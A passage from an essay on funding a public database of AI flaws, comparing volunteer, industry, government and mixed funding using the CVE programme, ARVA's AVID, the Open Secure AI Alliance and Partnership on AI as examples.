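Secure funding wouldn't solve all of the CVE programme's problems. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports that the programme had published more than 67,000 vulnerabilities by mid-September 2026 and expected 96,000 by the end of the year, partly because AI finds so many. That is about 260 a day, so the programme adds as many entries in three days as AVID has reports in total. CISA published a plan in September to improve the quality of the records. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that experts were sceptical, partly because CISA hadn't released the figures it would need to show any improvement.

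The CVE Program is more open than ARVA about who attends its board meetings. Its *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for August list who attended and, for most members, which organisation they belong to. Anyone who suspects that a software company has too much influence can at least see which companies were represented.

### Who should pay?

| Funding | Example | Independence | Continuity | Capacity |
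|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers and small grants | ARVA | No company controls the money, but leaders' jobs can create conflicts | Depends on spare time and the next grant | Low |
| Industry | Open Secure AI Alliance | Weak when a flaw embarrasses a member | Good while members benefit | High, with direct access to engineers |
| Government | CVE | Vendors don't pay, but politicians can interfere | Good with a protected budget, poor when a contract is about to expire | High |
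| Mixed | An alliance with several kinds of funder | Good if no funder dominates | Can survive the loss of one funder | Varies; raising the money takes work |

ARVA's volunteers have managed to keep AVID running for almost four years on little money, but the long gaps between new entries show the limits of this arrangement. If ARVA closed, others could copy the public data, but they would need to find people willing to check new reports.

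Companies have the money and staff to do this work quickly. NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026 to develop open AI security tools. According to THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026), its governance moved in September to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects, which the organisers called a neutral home. The move should make it harder for NVIDIA to run the alliance for its own benefit. It does less to protect against interests that all the members share, such as keeping unflattering measurements of their products out of the news. Industry money is therefore better suited to funding the sharing of attack methods than a public record of bias.

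**Government.** CISA has promised that CVE data will remain free and that the programme's leadership will be "conflict-free and vendor-neutral". Its cybersecurity chief, Nick Andersen, argued in *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program* that CISA should lead the programme. A government can pay for dull, permanent work that charities struggle to fund. But AI flaws are more political than software bugs. Officials in any administration would agree that a bug that lets a thief read files is a flaw, but they may disagree about whether a chatbot's answers on race or elections are biased. If a government were the only funder of an AI flaw database, it could change what counted as a flaw by changing the contract.

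A research institute can pay for staff without running the whole project. The Digital Safety Research Institute, part of UL Research Institutes, says one of its employees leads development of the AI Incident Database. If the institute changed its priorities, the database would have to replace that paid engineer, which would be hard for a volunteer project.

A mixed board can help prevent one interest from taking over. Partnership on AI's *Our Team* lists directors from Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI alongside people from the American Civil Liberties Union, the Ford Foundation and universities. Partnership on AI is a nonprofit that works on responsible AI and doesn't run a flaw database, but an alliance could use a similar board. Directors from AI companies could explain what their engineers need, as long as they had no say over entries about their companies' products.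 Equal seats would do less to limit the companies' influence if the companies supplied most of the budget, because the other directors would know the organisation couldn't survive without that money.

A database of AI flaws is probably best funded by several sources, with none paying more than about a quarter of the budget. Suppose an alliance spends $400,000 a year on four editors. If a funder that gives $100,000 leaves after an unwelcome entry, the alliance loses one editor, rather than all four as it would with a single funder, and can keep working while it looks for a replacement. ARVA has probably never spent close to $400,000 in a year, so it would first need to persuade several funders to pay for routine editing. Published accounts and a conflict-of-interest policy would help, since large funders often ask for both.
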